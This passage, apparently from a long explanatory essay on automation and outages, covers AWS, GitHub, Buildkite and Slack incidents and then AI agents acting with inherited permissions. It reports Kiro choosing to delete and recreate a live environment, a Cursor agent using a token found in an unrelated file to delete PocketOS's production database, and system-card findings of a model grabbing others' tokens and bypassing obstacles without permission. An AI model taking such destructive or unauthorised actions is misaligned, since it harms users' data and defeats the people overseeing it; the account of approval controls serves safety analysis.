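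Network Manager, which gives each new server its network connections, then fell behind because it had hours of delayed changes to distribute. From 6:21 AM, new servers were starting without a working connection, a problem that lasted until 10:36 AM. AWS removed the last limits on server launches at 1:50 PM.

In response, AWS promised to test how the server manager recovers from failure. It already tested the manager at large scale, but running many machines normally is different from recovering all their leases at once. AWS also promised to limit the work entering its network configuration systems based on the length of the queue, which will automate some of what the engineers did that morning.

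### Load balancers that withdrew working capacity

The servers without connections caused another failure, in AWS's Network Load Balancer service. Its health checks began testing new servers before the network configuration had reached them. The tests failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy, then often passed on the next attempt, so equipment repeatedly dropped out of service and came back.

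This flapping added load to the program that ran the health checks, slowing it down and delaying further checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that takes a whole group of data centers out of a customer's service. Connections failed for customers whose remaining capacity was too small.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 AM. All the healthy equipment returned to service and the connection errors stopped. The engineers had accepted the risk that, with failover off, the load balancers would not automatically steer traffic away from a group of data centers that had really failed. They turned failover back on at 2:09 PM, after new servers were working normally.

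Starting at 7:04 AM, the false results had also led to the termination of servers belonging to Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs on demand. AWS could hardly launch replacements that morning, so Lambda was short of capacity until 11:27 AM. The automation for Redshift, a database for analysis, also tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. It could not get new machines, and left customers' databases unusable in the middle of the change. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 AM on October 21, well after the official end of the event.

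An invalid response also did more harm than no response would have in AWS's own customer support system. The system had moved to another region as planned, and it was built to bypass a program that looks up account information if that program failed to respond. But the program returned invalid information, and the support system locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

Some customers took back control from their own automation. In *The AWS DynamoDB Incident*, the software company Tonkean recounts that, unable to replace any server it lost, it turned off automatic updates in Argo CD because its engineers feared the system might "self-heal" into collapse.

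Within days of the outage, Hochstein had argued in *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) that automation such as health checks removes a common kind of failure, but that the added complexity creates new kinds that are rarer and can be much worse. He noted that AWS's remedy for the load balancers, a rate limit on how much capacity one of them can remove, is also automation. He did not object to the limit, but he wanted AWS to invest as well in "human-controllable leverage points", meaning controls that let engineers change how a system behaves in a situation nobody planned for. The failover switch was one such control. Engineers also need enough expertise to know when to use these controls, and in this outage more than two and a half hours passed between when the problem was detected and when engineers decided to use the switch.

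### Switching the automation off worldwide, and on again

Every AWS region ran the same Planner and Enactors, so the race could have happened in any of them. At 5:38 AM on October 20, engineers finished disabling the DNS automation in all regions. They knew by then that a race had caused the outage but not exactly how. They could act on partial knowledge because AWS had built the system so that they could freeze it and keep the existing addresses in place. DynamoDB could not easily add capacity while the automation was off, but AWS forecasts demand weeks or months ahead and installs DynamoDB's capacity well before it is needed.

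In its written report, published three days after the outage, AWS said it would keep the automation off until it had fixed the race condition and added protections against incorrect plans. Howard said in December that the fix was ready and validated by October 22 and running in the first region by October 24. By October 28, it was in every region and the automation was back on, after a worldwide shutdown of about eight days.

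Ordinary tests are of little use for validating such a fix, because a test could run a million times without producing the order of events that causes the failure. AWS instead wrote a formal model, a mathematical description of the states the system can be in, and used a program to check every state for violations of the system's rules. AWS had modeled other parts of DynamoDB but not this one. When the engineers built the model, they found that the original design was correct and that small code changes over the years had introduced the race. A model made at the beginning would therefore have passed, and would have helped only if someone had kept comparing it with the code.

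Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, helped write the model and then compared it with the code that was running that day. Some of the differences it reported were only simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. It also searched the logs and singled out an error logged more than a minute after the outage began, which was an effect of the fault, not its cause. Howard praised his employer's product but was specific about where it had gone wrong. He said the log search still helped engineers narrow their own search, and that the results needed human judgment.

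Because of the model, AWS had good reason to believe that this race would not recur. But Muratori asked why a missing record could stop every Enactor, and fixing the race does not by itself answer that question.

Howard also described larger changes that AWS was making or considering. A single DNS plan had set DynamoDB's addresses for the whole region, which made capacity easier to manage but allowed one bad update to cut off every customer there. AWS had been dividing DynamoDB into isolated units called cells for years, but had not yet divided DNS management. Each cell will get its own name and DNS automation. Customers have to update their software before AWS can complete the change.

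Another idea is to separate urgent updates from routine ones. Most new plans came from routine changes in capacity or traffic, which could have taken hours to apply without harm. Howard said that with fewer plans the race would never have come to light. A slow lane for routine updates would reduce the number of plans and leave a fast lane for emergencies, such as moving customers away from a failing site. But AWS would then seldom use the fast lane and could not be sure it worked, whereas with a single lane every routine update also tests the emergency route. Howard had not decided which design was better.

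## GitHub and Buildkite, 2026: autoscalers that did not add capacity in time

An autoscaler can also do harm by failing to add capacity where it is needed. On August 17, 2026, traffic reached a new peak at GitHub, a website where software developers store and review code, and an autoscaler failed to enlarge a component that had run out of capacity. The outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. Eight days later, Buildkite, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies' software, went down for about half an hour. Its autoscaler kept requesting more workers, but a service they all depended on stayed the same size.

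### From a helper program to everyone's login

Some of GitHub's services run with a sidecar, a helper program that handles the service's network traffic. When a sidecar reaches its limit on simultaneous requests, further requests have to wait, even if the service itself has spare capacity.

GitHub's status report, which Pulsetic's *GitHub Status · History · Incident #6470* (2026) reproduces in full, traces the outage to a sidecar that reached its limit in a data center in the central United States. The autoscaling rule "watched host service but not sidecar limits", so the autoscaler added no capacity. Requests backed up, and four load balancers ran out of room for network connections. Authentication requests passed through the same equipment, so logins and permission checks slowed down or failed across many services at once. Programs that got no answer tried again, which added load to the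 full machines. At the peak, about a fifth of requests to the website and its programming interfaces failed, as did about half of the downloads of code archives.

Engineers moved some of the traffic to Virginia and then stopped the load-balancing software on all four machines. This brought most services back by 16:36 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began. Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, did not recover until 21:02. Slow responses had triggered an old bug in the code editor VS Code that made it retry far too often, and requests to the service that issues Copilot's access tokens rose from at most 9,000 a second to between 70,000 and 100,000. Hochstein (2026) remarks in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* that nobody can repair an editor on users' computers during an outage. GitHub's engineers instead blocked the token requests at the load balancers and let them back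 in gradually.

They also had to use a pull request, GitHub's standard way of proposing a code change, to reduce the retries made by GitHub's own gateway. The outage had disrupted pull requests, among other services. Hochstein wondered whether this made the repair harder, but GitHub has not said whether it did.

### A wrong rule and no recent change

The status report attributes the outage to "a misconfigured policy", a phrase ITPro used in its headline, *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*. Three days after the outage, GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, seemed to contradict this. In GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), he wrote of this outage and an earlier one on August 6: "Neither outage was caused by a code or configuration change."

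Both statements can be true, because a misconfiguration can exist long before it causes harm. The rule could have ignored the sidecar for months without consequence, as long as the sidecar stayed below its limit. Traffic then grew, and Fedorov reports that developers' monthly commits, or saved changes to code, had risen from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. The wrong settings behind Google's 2019 network outage had been harmless in the same way.

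GitHub has not said when the rule became wrong. Hochstein (2026), in *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy*, asks whether the rule existed before the sidecar. If it did, it may have been correct at first and become wrong when someone added the sidecar without changing the rule.

Fedorov's sentence is narrower than it sounds. A routine software release triggered the August 6 outage, which he also counts as free of any such cause. GitHub (2026) wrote in its availability report for August that the new code was not at fault, and engineers rolled it back to make sure. But replacing the running copies of the software briefly reduced capacity at one site, and the other sites could not make up the difference.

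The distinction matters to on-call engineers, who usually look first for a recent change to reverse. Google's engineers ended their 2016 outage that way before they knew its cause. On August 17, GitHub's engineers had no faulty change to reverse. At 16:16 UTC GitHub told users it was still looking for the root cause, and 20 minutes later it announced that it had found the component responsible.

### When a stuck service looks idle

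GitHub has not published which measurement its autoscaling rule used. Processor load is a common choice, but it can be badly misleading when a service is waiting for something other than the processor.

Suppose six replicas of a service have a target of 60% processor load, and the database they depend on becomes slow. Requests now spend most of their time waiting for the database, which takes almost no processing, so the replicas fill up with unfinished requests while their processor load drops to 20%. The Kubernetes autoscaling formula gives 6 × 20 / 60 = 2, so the autoscaler removes four of the six. If each replica can hold 100 requests at a time, the service's capacity falls from 600 to 200 just as requests are taking longer. If the remaining two replicas also show 20% load, the formula then gives one.

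Traffic at the messaging company Slack jumps overnight from the year's lowest level to one of its highest on the first working Monday of the year. Slack's servers were spread over several private networks, joined by hubs that AWS runs and is supposed to enlarge without customers having to ask. On that Monday in 2021, January 4, one hub did not grow fast enough and began to lose data. According to a report written by Laura Nolan (Slack, 2021), the web servers' processor load fell because they were waiting longer for replies, so Slack's own autoscaler shut some of them down. This abruptly disconnected several engineers who were logged in to those servers to investigate. The engineers then manually stopped the autoscaler from removing servers.

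Slack's autoscaler also used a second measurement, the share of each server's worker threads in use. A thread handles one request and stays occupied while it waits, so this measurement correctly showed that the servers were full. The autoscaler reversed direction and tried to add 1,200 servers in 14 minutes. But the program that prepares new servers had to work over the same failing network, and so many requests at once pushed it past a limit on open files and an AWS quota. Most of the new servers never became usable but still counted toward the maximum Slack had set for the group, so the autoscaler reached that maximum while Slack was short of working servers.

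Slack was usable again, though slow, by about 9:15 AM Pacific time, more than two hours after it went down. AWS engineers had to increase the hub's capacity manually. Surfing Complexity's *Slack's Jan 2021 outage* (2021) points out that the report describes one component after another reaching a limit, with no software bug, mistaken configuration change or corrupt data.

An autoscaler can also count incoming requests, which Hochstein suggests for services that are not limited by processor capacity. This would not have been enough at Slack, because the program that prepares servers would still have had to cope with the surge.

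### Buildkite's missing machines

Buildkite had spent four months moving its systems to a Kubernetes cluster at AWS. Buildkite (2026) published an unusually detailed report on the outage of August 25, which unfolded like this (times in UTC):

1. At 22:44 a software release started many extra replicas, which used up the spare room on the cluster's machines.
2. Some background workers were scaling out at the same moment. The new workers had nowhere to run until another controller had obtained more machines from AWS.
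3. Workers that are waiting for a machine do no work, so the measurements that had prompted the request did not improve. The autoscaler requested still more workers.
4. A flood of new replicas and machines put pressure on the cluster's internal DNS service.
5. The DNS service had a fixed size of three replicas. Lookups that had taken less than a millisecond now took about 780, unanswered ones piled up in memory, and Kubernetes restarted all three replicas when they exceeded their memory limits. Repeated lookups overwhelmed them again.

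Buildkite does not give the formula behind the third step, but a simple one shows how such a loop can keep increasing its own requests. If ten workers have a load 50% above target, the autoscaler requests 15. If it then counts the five workers that are still waiting, and the measured load has not changed, it requests 23 and then 35.

A maximum pool size normally stops this. Buildkite had recently split one pool of workers into two and given each the old pool's full maximum, which doubled the combined maximum. It planned to lower both maximums later. Hochstein (2026), in *Thoughts on the Buildkite Aug 25 incident*, notes that the high maximum was a precaution against running out of workers. He sees the outage as a case of both too much autoscaling and too little, because two control loops interacted badly and the DNS service did not autoscale.

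Buildkite had planned an autoscaler for the DNS service but had not treated it as urgent, because the service seemed to be handling its load. A faulty monitoring query had hidden that lookups were getting slower as the cluster grew. The applications had meanwhile become faster for other reasons, which masked the delay there too.

From 22:47 nobody could start a new build. Engineers paused releases and gave the DNS service more replicas and memory, and everything was working again by 23:16. Buildkite now intends to turn on AWS's autoscaler for the DNS service. According to AWS's *Scale CoreDNS Pods for high DNS traffic*, that autoscaler sizes the service by the number of machines and processor cores in the cluster. It would respond to a growing cluster but not to a burst of repeated lookups, because it too doesn't measure the actual load. Buildkite also plans to set a tested minimum size and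 alert engineers directly when lookups slow down, which should partly make up for this.

Three months earlier, Buildkite had the reverse of Reddit's problem. Buildkite's *Increased latency and error rates* (2026) reports that the company's engineers turned off autoscaling on the old system while they moved some services to the new one, then forgot to turn it on again after moving the services back. Some customers' notifications fell behind for up to 58 minutes.

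### Every team owns a control system

One of the two lessons Hochstein draws from the GitHub outage concerns who is responsible for autoscaling rules. Each service behaves differently under load, so each needs its own rule, with its own measurements and thresholds. Hochstein argues that a team that owns a service therefore also owns "an operational control system with custom parameters", which it can check properly only by putting the service under heavy load. He thinks such teams know their product but are almost certainly not experts in autoscaling, so he was not surprised that one had got a rule wrong. He was guessing about GitHub, which has not said who wrote the rule or whether anyone had tested it.

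If he is right, this is a mild form of unnoticed delegation. The team knows that an autoscaler is running and could change its settings in minutes. It doesn't know that the autoscaler will do nothing in a particular emergency, and it has no reason to find out during normal operation. Even a team that tests under load could miss the problem. Most of the load tests Hochstein has seen send extra traffic to a system that is already running steadily, and he has never seen one that starts a large number of replicas at once, which is what overwhelmed Buildkite's DNS service.

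### The component substitution fallacy

His other lesson is that a failed part may need repair but does not fully explain an outage. Such a part is easy to find and blame afterward. jmason.ie's *GitHub Status* (2026) summed up GitHub's report as "service meshes still suck", referring to the kind of software that supplies sidecars. The safety researcher David Woods calls blaming the failed part the component substitution fallacy. In a talk quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Missing the forest for the trees* (2023), he argues that every organization has limited money and time and cannot perfect every part, so any accident will expose weak ones. Repairing them is worthwhile, but treating them as the explanation is "a nice way to block seeing the system properties" and justifies a minimal response.

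Hochstein adds that any large system runs despite being full of undiscovered faults, so a fault in one part cannot be enough to bring it down. At GitHub, the faulty rule combined with rising traffic, automated downloading by outsiders, retries, overloaded load balancers and a shared route for authentication. He counted 17 contributing factors in Buildkite's report.

The faulty rule still mattered. If the autoscaler had enlarged the sidecar in time, the outage might never have started, although the load balancers would still have faced record traffic. Besides the rule, GitHub's list of repairs covers retry limits, load-balancer monitoring and the transfer of traffic between regions.

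The events before and after are better evidence for Woods's point. Overloaded sidecars had already contributed to GitHub's outage of August 6, and GitHub's repairs concentrated on the services involved. Eleven days later, a sidecar reached its limit again. This shows how little a repair to one part protects the others. It does not prove neglect, because eleven days was too little time to check every service.

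Buildkite went down again on September 9. Buildkite (2026) traces the outage to Redis, a data store that many of its services share and that accepts at most 65,000 connections per machine. Connection failures slowed requests, and the autoscaler responded by doubling the number of replicas within a minute. Each new replica opened more connections to Redis, which slowed requests further. The number of replicas kept rising until it reached its maximum, about five times the normal level. About 40 minutes after service recovered, a routine release restarted the loop. The DNS capacity added in August didn't help because the overload was in Redis.

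Buildkite then raised the load at which its autoscaler reacts and made it add replicas in smaller bursts, much like Nygard's governor. GitHub, whose autoscaler had done too little, planned more automated scaling. Both responses are sensible, but making an autoscaler slower to react to false alarms also makes it slower to meet real demand.

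## AWS Cost Explorer and PocketOS: AI agents using engineers' permissions

An autoscaler can do little besides add and remove servers, but an AI agent composes its own commands, so it can do anything its permissions allow, including things nobody had in mind when setting them. In December 2025 Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was working with an engineer's permissions when it reportedly decided to delete and rebuild a system that AWS customers were using, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor used a credential it had found in a file to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small software company.

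### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

The Financial Times broke the first story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. As The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes it, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and Kiro decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the collection of servers and settings that a service runs on. Rebuilding one from scratch is a common way to repair a test system, because it can be quicker than finding the fault, but it is a bad way to repair a system that customers are using.

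A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the results "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon had encouraged staff to use Kiro since launching it in July 2025. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, managers wanted 80% of employees to use it every week and tracked adoption closely.

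Amazon published a rebuttal, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, had failed, and only in one of 39 regions. Computing, storage, database and AI services had kept working, and no customer had contacted Amazon about the interruption. According to Amazon, the misconfigured role that caused the failure could have led to the same result with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. The company said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (the systems that customers use), because it tries to learn from every incident, however small.

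Amazon had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default requests authorization before taking any action. In its statements, Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not give another duration, and it does not dispute that Kiro chose the deletion.

The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The denial therefore addresses only where in the company the incident happened and doesn't settle what the AI tool did.

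### How an agent inherits permissions

On AWS, a role is a named set of permissions. An engineer who takes on a role receives temporary credentials, and AWS accepts or rejects each request according to what the role allows. An agent can end up with the same power in a few ordinary steps:

1. An engineer takes on a role that allows changing and deleting the servers of one service.
2. The engineer starts an agent on the same computer. Unless someone has set up separate credentials, the agent's commands use the engineer's.
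3. The agent composes a command to delete the servers.
4. AWS finds that the role allows deletion and carries out the command. It does not check whether a person or a program composed it.

The Financial Times described much the same arrangement at AWS, which treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the engineer's permissions.

A role usually permits more than its holder's work requires. Suppose it allows 200 kinds of operation and the engineer uses 15 of them. The other 185 may go unused for years without doing harm. An agent with the same role does not share the engineer's habits, and may use any of the 200 to finish its task.

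AWS would normally have required a second person to approve changes of this kind, but the Financial Times reported that the engineers did not need that approval in this case. Amazon has not explained why. In general, a company can enforce such a rule in the software that releases new code, but a command sent straight to the cloud provider bypasses that check. The rule can also be a written policy, which works because people know and follow it. Either kind of rule can work for years with people and still not apply to an agent.

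Kiro's request for authorization is a weaker check than a colleague's review, because the person who answers it started the agent and wants the task done. Users can also configure which actions Kiro may take without asking. Mandatory peer review restores review by a second person. Another remedy is to give each agent its own identity, with fewer permissions than the engineer has.

### An access error or an AI error

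Several points support Amazon's explanation. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, no matter who requested it. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by mistake. The remedy applies to both people and agents, much like Google's main remedy after its 2019 outage.

But the outage also required a decision to delete, and Kiro made it. An engineer who knew that customers were using Cost Explorer might well have looked for a less destructive fix. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them, but it published no figures to support this. Any tool could cause an error, but some may do so more often than others. Blaming only the role, or only the agent, is an example of what Woods calls the component substitution fallacy.

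The phrase "broader permissions than expected" matters more than the argument over blame because it amounts to an admission that people at Amazon did not know how much the engineer, and therefore Kiro, was able to do. The engineers knew that Kiro was running and had asked it to make changes, but nobody appears to have decided that it should be able to delete a live environment. Whoever configured the role presumably expected an engineer to use it, and the engineer was focused on the repair. Kiro got its authority by sharing a role that was already too broad for the engineer, whereas similar authority at UniSuper came from a default value.

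An agent with limited permissions can still influence what engineers do, as a separate incident in Amazon's retail business shows. The shopping site had four serious failures in one week in March 2026, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Amazon said that only one of the four involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". The tool made no changes itself, so the engineer would still have complied with a rule requiring a person to carry out every change.

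*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds details from internal documents that the Financial Times and CNBC saw. An early version of a meeting briefing listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but Treadwell's note suggests that engineers were using these tools before the company had decided how to supervise them.

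### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mainly car rental companies, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, is a detailed and angry account of what happened on Friday, April 24, 2026.

Cursor's agent was running Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. A credential there did not match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, which is Railway's name for a storage disk. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway one request, which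 took nine seconds to delete the volume containing the production database.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards without any record of what led to the action. The reply is more useful for the rule it quotes, which prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. A request to delete a disk at a cloud provider falls outside the wording of that rule, though hardly outside its intention. Crane concluded that written instructions to a model are advice, and that the limits have to be built into the systems that receive its requests.

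### Whose token it was, and what it could do

Later retellings changed the details. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says the agent found an AWS key. Crane describes a Railway token, as does Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), and both reproduce the same request to a Railway address. Crane and Railway each had reason to blame the other, so their agreement settles that the deletion involved a Railway token and no AWS credentials. The token belonged to PocketOS, and the agent found it on a PocketOS machine.

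Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said in a statement that the agent was a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted a fully permission API token" (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News). "Granted" is misleading, because nobody had given the agent the token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove custom domains for its services.

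This makes the PocketOS case harder to guard against than the one at AWS. An engineer could find out what Kiro could do by looking up one role. At PocketOS, what the agent could do also depended on every credential in every file it could read, including those people had stored for other purposes and forgotten.

Crane did not know what the token could do either. He wrote that he would never have stored it had he known it could delete production data, and that Railway's process for creating tokens gave no warning. In his view, every Railway token effectively had full access. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed. Railway could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but PocketOS had one that covered the whole account. He concedes that the process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access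 than the work required.

Each of them is partly right. Railway's limits determined where a token worked, but Crane wanted limits on what it could do there. The only such option Abdelwahab mentions is a login method for outside applications acting on a user's behalf. A token restricted to staging would have protected the database. But PocketOS presumably needed to manage domains for its production services, and a token restricted to production might still have been able to delete the production disk.

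### A delay that applied only to the dashboard

Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion. If a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, the web page for managing an account, Railway waited 48 hours before removing it and emailed the customer a link to restore it. But a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Abdelwahab explains that automated release scripts had always relied on the interface to carry out requests without a confirmation step.

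The safeguard therefore applied to people looking at a screen, but not to programs. Google's deletion notices had a similar gap in the UniSuper case.

Another Railway customer had lost data through the same request 11 days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reports trying to remove an extra volume from a database and deleting the one with the production data instead. antjanlaban does not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, that this was documented, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

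This supports Amazon's argument that a person can make the same error as an agent. It also weakens Abdelwahab's contrast between the two. He writes that people can distinguish production from staging, while an agent often can't, and that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help. The customer in April did ask for help, but only after confusing one volume with another. The clearer difference is that this customer meant to delete a volume, whereas nobody at PocketOS had asked for any deletion.

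Railway responded within days by extending the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. Abdelwahab wrote that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours". But in June, a customer deleted a live project from the command line, and according to the support reply in whoszsubham (2026), *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, deletions through the command line or the programming interface were still immediate and permanent. The April fix may have covered only volumes and not whole projects, or the reply may have relied on outdated information. In either case, a customer who had read Railway's announcement could reasonably have expected a delay and not received one.

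Railway also directs agents to a server built for them that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Users choose which projects an agent may reach, the tokens expire quickly, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab concludes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" there. That may be true of the server, but the agent at PocketOS did not use it. The agent wrote its own request and sent it to an older address. Having the server available would not have prevented this as long as the token was still in the file.

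### What PocketOS got back

At first PocketOS seemed to have lost three months of data. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deleted its backups, and the newest other copy was from January. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

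The data could be recovered because Railway keeps a separate set of backups off-site in case of hardware failure or a disaster at a data center. Crane announced the recovery in a post that Tom's Hardware reproduced, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data again. The agent's request had made the ordinary backups appear unavailable but had not destroyed every copy. Reports that the agent had deleted the database "and its backups" therefore matched what Crane could see that weekend but were wrong about the final loss.

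Cooper and Crane both told ABC News that the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. Most of the delay came from confirming that a usable copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it. Railway has since begun delaying the deletion of backups too.

### Warnings about the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, had described similar behavior in February. In one internal trial, Anthropic employees asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, where it had no login. Instead of asking for one, it found another user's access token on an internal system and used that. In another trial, it needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do it. It found a Slack token and used it to post a question in a public channel from its user's account.

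Anthropic then had an older model check about 10% of the actions Claude Opus 4.6 took during employees' everyday programming. This revealed occasional further cases of Opus 4.6 aggressively acquiring tokens. In one incident employees reported, Opus 4.6 shut down all of the user's processes after concluding that one it had started was broken.

The test results were mixed. In more than a hundred realistic programming scenarios, some of which involved deleting data volumes, Claude Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor. But a model that is more cautious on average can still have rare serious failures, and one was enough to cause the PocketOS incident. In other tests, where the model operated programs through their windows and buttons, it frequently worked around obstacles without permission, even when its instructions discouraged this. Those tasks differ from the one at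 PocketOS, but the results support Crane's view that written instructions are a poor substitute for a limit the model cannot bypass.

Anthropic had published all this in a document of over 200 pages more than two months before the deletion. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." He had chosen what he considered the best model on the market and given it explicit safety rules.

### Later evidence from 2026

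A less well-documented case followed in the autumn, when an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and was working without supervision. If so, somebody had given the agent that access, unlike at PocketOS. But these are press reports, and without an account from the production company, it is unclear whether anyone knew that this access let the agent delete the finished episodes.

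*PGAIBench and AAA* (November 2026) describes an experiment that gives a better idea of what a second reviewer can catch. PostgresAI, which sells tools for the Postgres database, let leading AI models make changes to live test databases. Models acting alone broke the databases 13 times. The company then divided the work. One AI model, the Analyst, investigates, drafts a change and rehearses it on a copy of the database. A second, the Auditor, reviews the request and the measurements from the rehearsal, and can approve the change, reject it or send it back. Only the Actor, a conventional program that follows fixed rules, can write to the real database, and only after approval.

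This arrangement blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 99.7% of the safe ones. The company has a commercial interest in the result, and 13 harmful changes are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the result suggests that a two-person rule can work when both reviewers are AI models, provided that the software enforces it. The design also depends on the Actor being the only route to the database. If the Analyst could read a file containing a forgotten token with write permission, it could change the database without going through the Auditor or the Actor.

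## AI agents as first responders to outages

Kiro and the agent at PocketOS did their damage with access that people had set up for other purposes. Cloud providers now sell agents that diagnose and repair outages, and customers deliberately connect these agents to their live systems. AWS and Microsoft both let their agents make changes, but under very different limits.

### What the agents read and what they may change

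AWS DevOps Agent searches a customer's measurements, logs, code and release history for the cause of a fault. In December 2025 AWS was still advising customers to give it read-only permissions. Since August 25, 2026, it can also make changes if the customer creates a role for this purpose and turns the feature on. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature and quoted AWS's guide to it. As Takayama and AWS describe it, a change takes four steps:

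1. The agent proposes one operation on a named resource, with instructions for undoing it.
2. It pauses until an operator approves or rejects the proposal.
3. AWS issues temporary credentials that allow only that operation on that resource.
4. The agent makes the change and checks whether the problem has gone.

The ready-made role that AWS supplies allows nearly every operation except managing accounts, identities and credentials. But the agent's temporary credentials cover only the approved operation, which must also be on AWS's list of supported ones. Even with the operator's approval, the agent won't delete resources, change permissions boundaries, or pass a role to another service, which could extend its reach indirectly. Under these rules, Kiro should not have been able to delete the Cost Explorer environment.

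The list also blocks useful repairs. Takayama deleted a firewall rule, which cut an application off from its database. The agent produced a plan to restore the rule but could not carry it out, because the list did not include that operation. In a second test, the agent added a missing network route after Takayama pressed Approve, and the application recovered.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has a much wider range and can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* describes three modes. In ReadOnly mode, the agent monitors and never acts. In Review mode, it proposes a change and waits for approval. In Autonomous mode, it acts at once and reports afterwards. The mode determines only whether the agent asks first, while its permissions determine what it can reach.

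Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for production incidents but describes the defaults confusingly. The text calls Review "the default mode", while a table lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, which are customers' instructions for handling particular kinds of incident. Review is the default for the agent as a whole, and applies where a plan has no mode of its own. A customer who read only the first statement could create a plan, leave the mode unchanged and end up with an agent that repairs production without asking. UniSuper's deletion date also came from a default, but Microsoft's customers can see and change this one.

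Review mode shows the Approve and Deny buttons only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send an email or post a message without approval unless the customer adds other controls. In 2025 Microsoft explained that even an agent in "read-only" mode sometimes received contributor access, which normally allows changes, so that it could read configuration data.

### How well agents repair outages

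Researchers test these abilities by breaking a live application on purpose and giving an agent the tools to investigate and repair it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 such problems on Kubernetes and adds harmless disturbances as distractions. Diagnosis succeeded in 38.1% to 72.6% of attempts and repair in 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and model. The agents handled application faults well but did much worse when the cause was in another layer, such as the operating system or hardware.

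One test problem for agents recreates a self-sustaining overload like the one that kept AWS from launching servers in October 2025. Requests time out after 50 milliseconds, and the application may retry each one 30 times. A brief strain on the processor starts a storm of retries that continues after the strain ends, so an agent looking for a broken component may not find one.

In the autumn, *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) put newer models through a stricter test, giving agents an hour for each of 20 repairs to an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service. A repair passed only if the service stayed healthy under continuing traffic, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of whatever had triggered the fault, and the agent left protected data and unrelated settings alone. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. Across eight models, raising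 the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the average cost of a trial more than doubled.

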